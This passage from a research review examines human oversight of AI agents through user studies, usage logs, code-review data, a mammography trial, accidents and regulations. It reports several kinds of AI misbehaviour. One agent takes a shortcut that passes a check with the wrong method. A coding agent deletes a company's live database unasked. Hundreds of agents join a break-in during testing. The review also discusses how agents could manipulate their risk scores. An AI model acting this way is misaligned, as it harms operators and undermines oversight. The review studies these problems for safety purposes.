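Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Hossain and colleagues compared the last two displays to isolate the effect of stating the consequence. After statistical adjustment, reviewers who saw the consequence approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often, but the plausible range was from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. Their confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better, so the display doesn't seem to have merely made them more confident.

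The stated consequence didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several files. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed from one file to another. These tasks had at most 12 steps, and a large maintenance plan would contain far longer chains.

Reading the fullest display took about 17 seconds longer than reading a short description. A waterworks operator who approved 300 valve movements a day would need nearly an hour and a half more each day to read the fullest display for all of them. The town could spare the extra time for valves on a hospital's supply, but probably not for every valve.

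These consequences came from a trusted record of which files the agent had used, not from a model's forecasts, and the volunteers saw only correct ones. In a separate test without volunteers, the software that keeps this record detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions automatically, it cut the share of attempts that ended in harm from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. Such a record can show what is in a file but not how a town's pipes will behave in ten years.

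A clearer display can also raise confidence without improving judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lets users edit its plan. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), simulated users made the agent more accurate when they were more capable than it or had extra information, but the real people in the 2026 studies often missed its mistakes. When they asked it to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result.

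Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are rough. It also used finished tasks, so it tested the display as an aid to review rather than as a preview.

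People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Across three earlier designs, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. This suggests that a preview should describe the result and compare it with what the user asked for. People still wanted some account of the process, because they felt lost without it.

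Approving a plan in advance has similar problems. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) compared people who helped to revise an agent's plan with people who left the planning to the agent, and measured how well each person's trust in the plan matched its quality. On some tasks, the match was worse among people who had helped. It was also poor on high-risk tasks where every initial plan had flaws, which are the tasks where good judgement matters most. Helping to revise a plan may therefore not make people better judges of it.

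Asking for approval partway through a task has clearer benefits. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that asking for confirmation during a long task cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. An error found halfway through wastes less work than one found at the end. This supports splitting the maintenance plan into stages, whether or not the AI forecasts the results of each stage.

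*From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes a fuller preview. Before committing to an action, an agent would show the user several possible futures with the risks, trade-offs and uncertainties of each. For the water network, this would resemble a table comparing the old design with the new one. The proposal is plausible but untested. *Foresee* (2026), a related study that gave users generated previews of the next steps in their own tasks, suggests one difficulty. Users could understand that a warning described a hypothetical mistake and still see little reason to look at it. They needed to know what they could check or change at that moment.

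None of these user studies asked people to approve an agent's action based on a model's forecast. The reviewers worked from records and plans, while software judged the forecasts. The contractors who rated imagined clips for Rahtz and colleagues came closer to what a town would have to do, but they only had to recognise a cliff edge.

### Forecasting the news and forecasting one's own effects

An AI that forecasts public events well may still be poor at forecasting the results of its own actions. Public events are convenient for testing because their outcomes become known whatever the forecaster says, and many models can answer the same questions. But if an agent forecasts the results of two network designs, only the forecast for the chosen design can be checked.

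The agent also has to forecast its own later behaviour. Whether opening a valve empties the reservoir may depend on which valves the agent opens next. An agent might understand the pipes perfectly and still give a bad forecast because it misjudged what it would do later. And unlike someone forecasting an election, it may gain from a false forecast that changes the decision.

Zhao and colleagues measured this kind of accuracy on recordings of agents at work. Seven models predicted whether an agent's next action would break a safety rule, and whether its later actions would, up to five steps ahead in the office tasks. To be right about a later step, a model had to predict both the agent's action and its consequences. Several models identified far fewer of the risky steps when predicting beyond the next action.

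The predictors' overall accuracy often stayed fairly high, but that measure can be misleading. If 10 of 1,000 valve movements would cause harm, a predictor that labeled every movement safe would be 99% accurate and would miss all 10. An overseer therefore needs to know what share of the harmful actions a predictor finds and how many false alarms it raises.

Errors also build up from step to step, and the year's maintenance plan has hundreds of entries, many of which depend on earlier ones.

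Zhao and colleagues also kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and took forecasts from two other models. Optional forecasts again made the agent less safe at office work, while enforced ones again made it safer but somewhat worse at the work. In this small test, neither the agent's own model nor an outside one had a clear advantage as the forecaster.

The recordings contain only the actions that agents took, so developers can't use them to check a model's predictions about the alternatives. For work on a computer, developers could check these predictions by making two copies of the system and trying one option in each. A waterworks could do this with its billing software but not with its water network, so accurate predictions about the software would be only indirect evidence of how well the model predicts events in the network.

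### A score that divides radiologists' attention

A prediction can also help overseers by showing them which cases need the most attention, even if it doesn't describe any outcome. The strongest evidence for this comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every scan in Sweden, and the trial compared this with a system in which AI helped decide how many would read each one.

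The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also helped the radiologists interpret the scans.

In an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when they had AI support and 5.1 when they didn't, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. That difference could have been due to chance. In both groups, 1.5% of women had false alarms.

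Later analyses gave clearer results. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, gives these figures:

| Measure | Result with AI support, compared with two readers |
|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening | 6.4 per 1,000 women, up from 5.0 |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower |
| Interval cancers | 12% lower, though possibly by chance |
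| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% in both groups |

Interval cancers appear between screenings, after a scan that seemed clear. They matter because some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always a benefit. If the lighter workload had led radiologists to miss dangerous cancers, more interval cancers should have appeared. The trial was designed to show that AI support did no worse than two readers on this measure, and the 12% fall doesn't establish that it did better.

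Reading 1,000 scans twice each takes 2,000 readings, and a 44% cut leaves 1,120. If workload is simply the number of readings, about 120 in every 1,000 scans got a second reader.

The radiologists may have found more cancers because the second reading went to the scans that needed it, or because the software helped them interpret each scan. The trial introduced both changes at once, so it is good evidence for the whole arrangement but weaker evidence for using a score to allocate attention.

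A score can also be much better at picking out the cases people already catch than the ones they miss. In Norwegian records, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the scans that came before an interval cancer would have had a single reader, though some of those cancers may not have been visible yet.

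The trial's result is hard to apply to agents. In the trial, a radiologist still read every scan, whereas an organisation that used risk scores for its agents would probably not review most low-scoring actions. Screening programmes also collect large numbers of similar scans and find out within a few years which women had cancer. A waterworks could build up a similar record for its valves, but it would have none for a new network.

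Unlike a scan, an agent could also influence its own score. If it had learned which actions attract a second reviewer, it could choose actions that score low, or split one risky change into several that each look harmless. If the same model both planned and scored an action, a single misunderstanding could lead it to plan something dangerous and rate it as safe.

Another Swedish arrangement avoids part of this risk by using the score only to add review. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* also describes, two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's result. A scan with a high enough score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it, and this was found to be better than conventional reading. It saves no reading time, but a misleadingly low score can't remove a reviewer. A town could start the same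 way with its valves, and drop the second check only after the scores had proved reliable on movements whose results it knew.

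## How much people oversee deployed systems

People in the experiments oversaw an AI because a researcher asked them to. At work, people decide for themselves how closely to watch an AI, usually while trying to finish something else. Usage records and surveys give some idea of whether they watch larger tasks more closely.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and the company's Claude models. Some came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest came from customers who build their own agents on Claude. For these, the researchers could see only individual tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending an email) and the context of each.

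By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does from when it starts until it stops.

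Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so those who remained were more trusting. An interruption in 9% of turns also doesn't show that anyone was watching the rest.

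People sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting a mistake. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and an agent can do a lot in that time before anyone looks.

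Data from Anthropic's staff provide the best hint that people have good reason to intervene less. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded, so a session with a mistake it failed to recognise could count as a success.

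### Simple and complex tasks

In the customers' data, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. The share of tool calls with nobody involved was therefore about two and a half times as high on highly complex tasks.

Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks. The percentages are shares of actions rather than of tasks. At those rates, if a simple task takes three actions and a complex one takes 300, people would be involved in at most three actions on the simple task and about 200 on the complex one. Total human effort can therefore rise with the size of a task even as the share of actions involving people falls.

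Claude Code's records show that users interrupted it more often as tasks became more complex. It stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

It is less clear whether people pay more attention to irreversible actions. Only 0.8% of the customers' tool calls, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 sampled, appeared to be irreversible, and 73% of all calls appeared to have a person in the loop. The article doesn't give the overlap between these two groups. Both figures would be the same whether all of the irreversible calls had a person in the loop or none did.

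Anthropic also had Claude score actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for independence, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for independence, while trading cryptocurrency scored 2.2 and 7.7. In these two groups, the riskier action had less independence, as one would hope. But hiding code that steals access keys scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for independence. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests, but can't tell them apart from real use.

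Anthropic was measuring its own product, and its conclusion that regulators should not require people to approve every action suits a company that sells agents. The data cover only Anthropic's models, and nearly half of the customers' tool calls were for software engineering. Privacy restrictions kept the researchers from inspecting the conversations, so they relied on Claude's labels. In the checks they could make, Claude sometimes labeled human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% are upper limits on the involvement visible in the records. Some customers may also review the work later, which the records would not show.

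### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to oversight when AI increases the amount of work to check. It uses development records from 802 developers at one software company, covering January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before the author merges it into the main code.

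The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He et al. estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46, based on comparing developers' output with their own earlier output and with their colleagues' output in the same month.

The company was also growing, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

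| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Only approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number that a person reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, while the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

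The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers had no more time for careful reading than before and approved the extra pull requests quickly, though a reviewer may also approve without comment after reading a change closely and finding nothing wrong.

### What flat revert rates leave open

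The company's records showed no obvious damage from the reduced human review. Developers merged AI-written pull requests at about the same rate as others. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than a new feature.

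He and his colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence that the reviews were as good as before. Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. A security hole that nobody has found doesn't lead to a revert, nor does a bug that someone fixes with a later change. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer of its faults. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because reviewers who approved everything would keep it high.

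The number of reverts can also rise while their share of all changes falls. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts. The share of changes reverted would then fall by about a fifth, but if each reverted change did as much harm as before, the total harm from them would rise by 40%.

The rates may have stayed steady because the AI wrote better code than people did, because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because the earlier human reviews had prevented few reverts. The company could test these explanations by randomly assigning similar changes to human or automated review and counting the faults that emerged over the following year.

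The company wanted its developers to use AI tools heavily and set no limit on their use, so other companies may see smaller increases in output. Evidence from elsewhere shows some of the same reduction in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use.

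By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024 on changes made with AI, and 46% as many on other changes. Because the rate fell for both, reviewers may have been short of time for all code, although some of the other changes may also have involved AI that left no trace.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although one would expect the people least familiar with a program to need the most checking. When changes were made without AI, core members got the faster approval and lighter scrutiny.

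The evidence is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined received more comments on average than those written by people, even though developers merged them faster. Quick approval can therefore follow a reasonable amount of discussion. The paper suggests one possible reason for the speed, which is that the agents' changes may be narrower and easier to assess.

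### What managers say they want

Usage records show what people do, but not how much oversight they think a task deserves. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy about this. In an earlier round of the same survey, about 73% of respondents were chief executives or board members.

Each manager imagined needing more capacity for work that entry-level employees usually do. Of these managers, 730 were randomly assigned to read about standardised, clearly structured tasks, such as maintaining data or handling routine enquiries. The other 705 read about tasks that needed professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations. Both groups then rated how important it would be for a person to critically review the AI's results, from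 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important).

The average was 4.32 for the standardised tasks and about 0.15 higher for the complex ones. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% range runs from about 0.04 to 0.25. Complexity had a larger effect on managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring somebody, which was 0.54 points lower for the complex tasks on a similar scale.

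The average answer to the oversight question started only 0.68 points below the top of the scale, which limits the differences the question can measure. The increase was about a fifth of that gap. A manager who gave both kinds of task a 5 might still want ten minutes of checking for one and two days for the other, and the scale would not record the difference. A question about hours or money would have no upper limit.

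The managers were answering a hypothetical question, so they didn't have to pay reviewers or delay any work. Rost and Stephany caution that the answers may not match what the managers' firms would do. The two descriptions also differ in more than complexity, since a bad individual recommendation may do more harm than an error in routine data. The experiment shows that managers want somewhat more oversight of individual recommendations, but not whether they want it because the work is harder to do, harder to check or more harmful when it goes wrong.

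Together with Anthropic's data, this suggests that people think checking matters more for complex work but see a smaller share of the steps when an agent does that work. However, the two groups are very different, and no study has yet compared the same people's opinions with their behaviour.

### A correct result from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes what a reviewer has to do to find a mistake, which logs and surveys don't show. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team was testing how well AI agents perform ordinary research tasks.

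One task used video of fruit flies to compare their speeds when a small light was on and when it was off. The agent was supposed to average the speeds for each fly and then average those results across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. The lead researcher described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

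In another task, an agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. The researcher could quickly check on a graph whether the left and right legs alternated, as they should in a walking fly. But the team used one programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one. An agent that overlooked this would attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

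The team had set these tasks itself and knew the correct answers. A scientist using an agent for new research would have no reference answer, and might have less time to look through the agent's steps. The record of those steps can be long even for a small task. Passi and Singh cite five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents were farthest apart. The messages would take about half an hour to read.

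The researchers also disagreed about how much of the method to put in their instructions. Detailed instructions prevented some mistakes, but they could give away so much of the solution that a success was weak evidence of the agent's ability. Sparse instructions left more decisions to the agent. In one small test, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost less to run. Counting approvals leaves out the oversight people do by writing careful instructions, so people who give few approvals may have done much of their oversight beforehand.

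Like Gaube and colleagues, Passi and Singh conclude that people can't intervene effectively without the right information and enough control. Their fieldwork gives clear examples of what can go wrong without them, but it doesn't show how often this happens, especially since the scientists they observed were looking for failures.

### Waiting for the system to ask

Some deployed systems, including Claude Code to some extent, already work alone until they need help. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get approval before acting in 11%.

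Driverless taxis can use the same arrangement, called oversight by exception. The car drives itself and contacts a remote worker when, for example, it can't find a way round a blocked lane. The number of cars per worker roughly measures how much human attention each car gets, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often cars contact workers and how long they wait for a response.

Suppose each car needs 90 seconds of help an hour. A worker who covers 20 cars will be busy for half of each hour. If better software halves the need for help, the same worker can cover 40 cars without being any busier. The company could also reach the same ratio of 40 cars per worker without improving the software, but the worker would then have no spare time and requests would start to queue.

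Averages also don't show when many cars need help at once. If a flood closes several streets and ten cars request help from the same worker at the same time, the last will wait more than 13 minutes. A car also won't request help if its software misinterprets the road and doesn't detect the error. A company would therefore need to record waiting times and incidents in which a car should have requested help but didn't, as well as its staffing ratio.

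### Earned trust or fatigue

These records show how much oversight people did but not how much the work needed, so none of them measures the oversight gap. An operator who approves all requests may have learned that the system is reliable, or may have stopped reading them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, emphasise the second possibility. They describe approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also link overseers' loss of skill to Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, in which operators are least prepared when they most need to take over. They add that developers train AI systems on human feedback, so poor oversight could shape later systems.

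The paper's proposed remedies include pausing at important decisions, rotating the people who oversee an agent and maintaining those people's skills in the underlying work. It is a position paper and reports no new measurements. Much of its evidence on declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and its evidence on coding agents includes developers' own accounts. Passi also co-wrote the laboratory fieldwork and Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with developers, so these works are not fully independent of one another.

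Fatigue is plausible, given how much time people spend with these systems. According to a later analysis by Anthropic, the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool. Checking everything can be unpleasant even over a short period. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many of them tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the AI tended to go wrong and concentrating on borderline cases. Someone who checks fewer items may therefore be overseeing the system more sensibly.

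Approval rates alone can't show whether an AI's proposals have improved or its overseer has become less careful. Suppose a waterworks operator used to refuse three in every 100 valve movements that an AI proposed, and now refuses one. If the AI used to propose three harmful movements in 100 and now proposes one, the operator may be doing the job as well as ever. If it still proposes three, the operator is missing at least two of them. The town can find out only if someone else carefully checks a random sample of all the proposals, including the approved ones.

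Other measurements would help to separate the explanations:

| What to measure | If trust is earned | If people are fatigued |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions among those approved quickly | Rare | More common than among those approved slowly |
| Planted faults that reviewers catch during a shift | About as many late as early | Fewer after many requests, more after a break |
| Time spent on irreversible actions | Stays high | Falls along with the rest |
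| Checking after the system makes a serious mistake | Increases for similar tasks | Changes little or soon drops again |

A comparison of quick and slow approvals would have to use similar actions, since people may spend longer on difficult ones. Any planted faults would have to be ones that reviewers could catch when fresh, and the organisation would have to stop those faults from taking effect. Randomly giving some reviewers fewer requests would be a stronger test. If those reviewers caught more faults of the same kind, the others had too much to do.

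Operators can also be right to trust a system with common actions but wrong to trust it with rare ones. If one in 10,000 approved actions were harmful, an auditor would have to check about 30,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An operator could approve valve movements for years without a bad result and still have little evidence about an unusual movement that might burst a water main.

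Chan and colleagues suggest that recording how researchers divide their time is one of the most feasible places for AI companies to start. These records could show that people were spending less time on review, but not whether they were missing more faults. Chan and colleagues also propose counting defects, which could help answer that question but takes the most effort of the oversight measures recommended to companies.

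## Accidents, and the thresholds that rules set

Most actions in those workplace records did no harm that anyone noticed. Accident reports cover the actions that did, so they can show which kinds caused damage and how long people took to stop them. Two of the four accidents below involved AI agents in 2026. The other two involved ordinary software that also acted faster than people could check.

### Four accidents compared

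On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital received 212 small orders from customers. Its software was supposed to send each order to the stock market in pieces and stop when the order was complete, but a fault made it keep sending pieces. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a legal order by the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the software made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

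The average trade was for about 100 shares and cost Knight about $115. Few people would think a trade that small worth reviewing, and at five seconds each, reviewing them all would have taken one person more than 5,500 hours.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but took much longer to stop the system. Their monitoring screen didn't show the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. They also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and one attempt spread the fault from one server to seven others.

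The fault arose because a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the accident. That check would have taken far less work than reviewing the four million trades that resulted, which nobody could have done in time.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, caused harm more slowly. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records and often sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Hundreds of thousands of people received notices, many for debts they didn't owe. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many notices went out without a proper review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating complaints by early 2017, but the scheme continued for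 more than two years after that.

A single act caused the accident at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database while doing routine work in a test environment. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the accident to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and that nobody had asked for it.

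Crane alerted Railway, the company that hosted the database, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and drivers were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records and emails.

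Railway eventually recovered the data, which Crane confirmed on 27 April in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware. An act that had looked permanent was reversible, but the rental firms had already gone a weekend without their records. Crane and Railway both have commercial reasons to present the accident in their own way, but their accounts agree on the main events.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company now delays all such deletions by 48 hours, during which a customer can undo them. With that delay, nobody would have had to approve the deletion beforehand, and Crane could still have cancelled it ten minutes after it happened, though the delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within the 48 hours.

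OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

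| Accident | One act | Number | Could people undo it? | When somebody noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | A trade of about 100 shares | Over 4 million trades | Only by trading again, at a loss | At once, but stopping it took 45 minutes |
| Robodebt | A debt notice | Hundreds of thousands | They could refund money, but not undo the distress | By early 2017, but it ran until 2019 |
| PocketOS | Deleting a company's database | One | Yes, after about three days | Within ten minutes |
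| Hugging Face | One agent's part in a break-in | About 700 agents | They could shut the agents out, but not undo the access | Within five days; OpenAI traced it to its agents after nine |

A rule that required approval only for large acts would have covered the database deletion but none of Knight's trades. Noticing the harm was also only part of the problem, because Knight's staff and the Australian authorities knew something was wrong long before the harm stopped.

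### How often similar acts went well

Accident reports can't show how dangerous a kind of action usually is, because they leave out the occasions when it went well. Suppose AI agents caused ten disastrous deletions in a year. That would be one in 100 if they made 1,000 deletions in total, but one in a million if they made ten million.

This greatly affects how much checking is worthwhile. At the higher rate, a $2 check that catches eight in ten disasters pays for itself if a disaster would cost more than $250. At the lower rate, the disaster would have to cost more than $2.5 million. Anthropic's usage records count apparently irreversible actions but don't show how many did harm.

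Judging agents fairly also requires knowing how often people make the same mistakes. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway customer reported deleting the wrong storage volume on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS accident, and losing their company's live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. This mistake, apparently made by a person, led to a short exchange on a support page, while the agent's mistake made the news. A collection of accidents from news reports would therefore tend to exaggerate how much worse agents are than people.

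Hindsight can also make a warning seem clearer than it was. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30 on the morning of the accident, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Whether a careful reader would have been alarmed depends on how many similar emails arrived on an ordinary morning.

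These limits matter less when the question is whether something can happen at all. Knight's accident alone shows that very small actions can add up to an enormous loss, however many days of normal trading came before it.

### What puts a decision over the line

Lawmakers have to choose which decisions need oversight without knowing most of these rates. The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. The uses it lists as high-risk include screening job applicants, deciding who receives welfare benefits, and serving as a safety component in the water supply. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. This requirement doesn't depend on the number of decisions, so it applies equally to a system that screens ten job applicants a year and one that screens ten thousand.

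Under Article 14, oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to stop the system. The article gives no formula for how many reviewers or hours a given level of risk requires.

It is more specific about remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

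These duties don't apply yet. An amending law has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the high-risk list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

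Article 22 thus depends on the stakes for one person and on whether a human takes part in the decision. This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the article this way in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The EDPS similarly suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding on its own.

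The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and which Knight broke, requires a broker's systems to block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital limit. The systems must also block orders whose price or size suggests an error, either individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. Each firm sets its own thresholds. The rule doesn't require a person to approve any trade.

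A limit of this kind could have stopped Knight's accident almost immediately. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. If they had all gone into that account at a steady rate, an automatic limit would have stopped the trading within the first second.

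The companion report to the Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), ties human approval of an AI agent's actions to their risk and reversibility. It cites guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which lists four reasons to require approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour, and a boundary set by the user. The report describes itself as a scientific consensus, has no legal force, and leaves each organisation to decide what counts as high stakes.

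It also describes ways to reduce the need for approval. One proposal groups an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. Another, which IBM calls a containment ladder, slows a misbehaving agent or cuts off its access to sensitive resources before shutting it down.

Statements about nuclear weapons set a simpler threshold. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had gone further, promising to keep a person involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. The wider promise matters because a leader with only minutes to decide depends on warning systems. A president could make the decision personally and still be acting on an AI's false alarm. Both statements are political commitments that other countries can't easily verify.

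| Rule or statement | What crosses the line | Dimension of scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A use on the high-risk list or in certain regulated products | Stakes, then autonomy |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision about someone with no human taking part | Stakes for one person |
| US market access rule | Orders past a preset limit, which software must block | Size, total amount, number in a short period |
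| Singapore guidance | A high-stakes, irreversible or unusual action, or one past a user's boundary | Stakes and reversibility |
| Nuclear statements | Any decision to use a nuclear weapon | Stakes and reversibility |

No row includes the difficulty of assessing a decision, though nearly all include its stakes. Bengio and colleagues advise organisations to consider an action's complexity, but they don't say how complex an action must be before it needs a person. None of these thresholds depends on the capability gap between an AI and its overseer. A strict rule could therefore cover a town's redesign of its water network because of the stakes, whether or not anyone in town could understand the plan.

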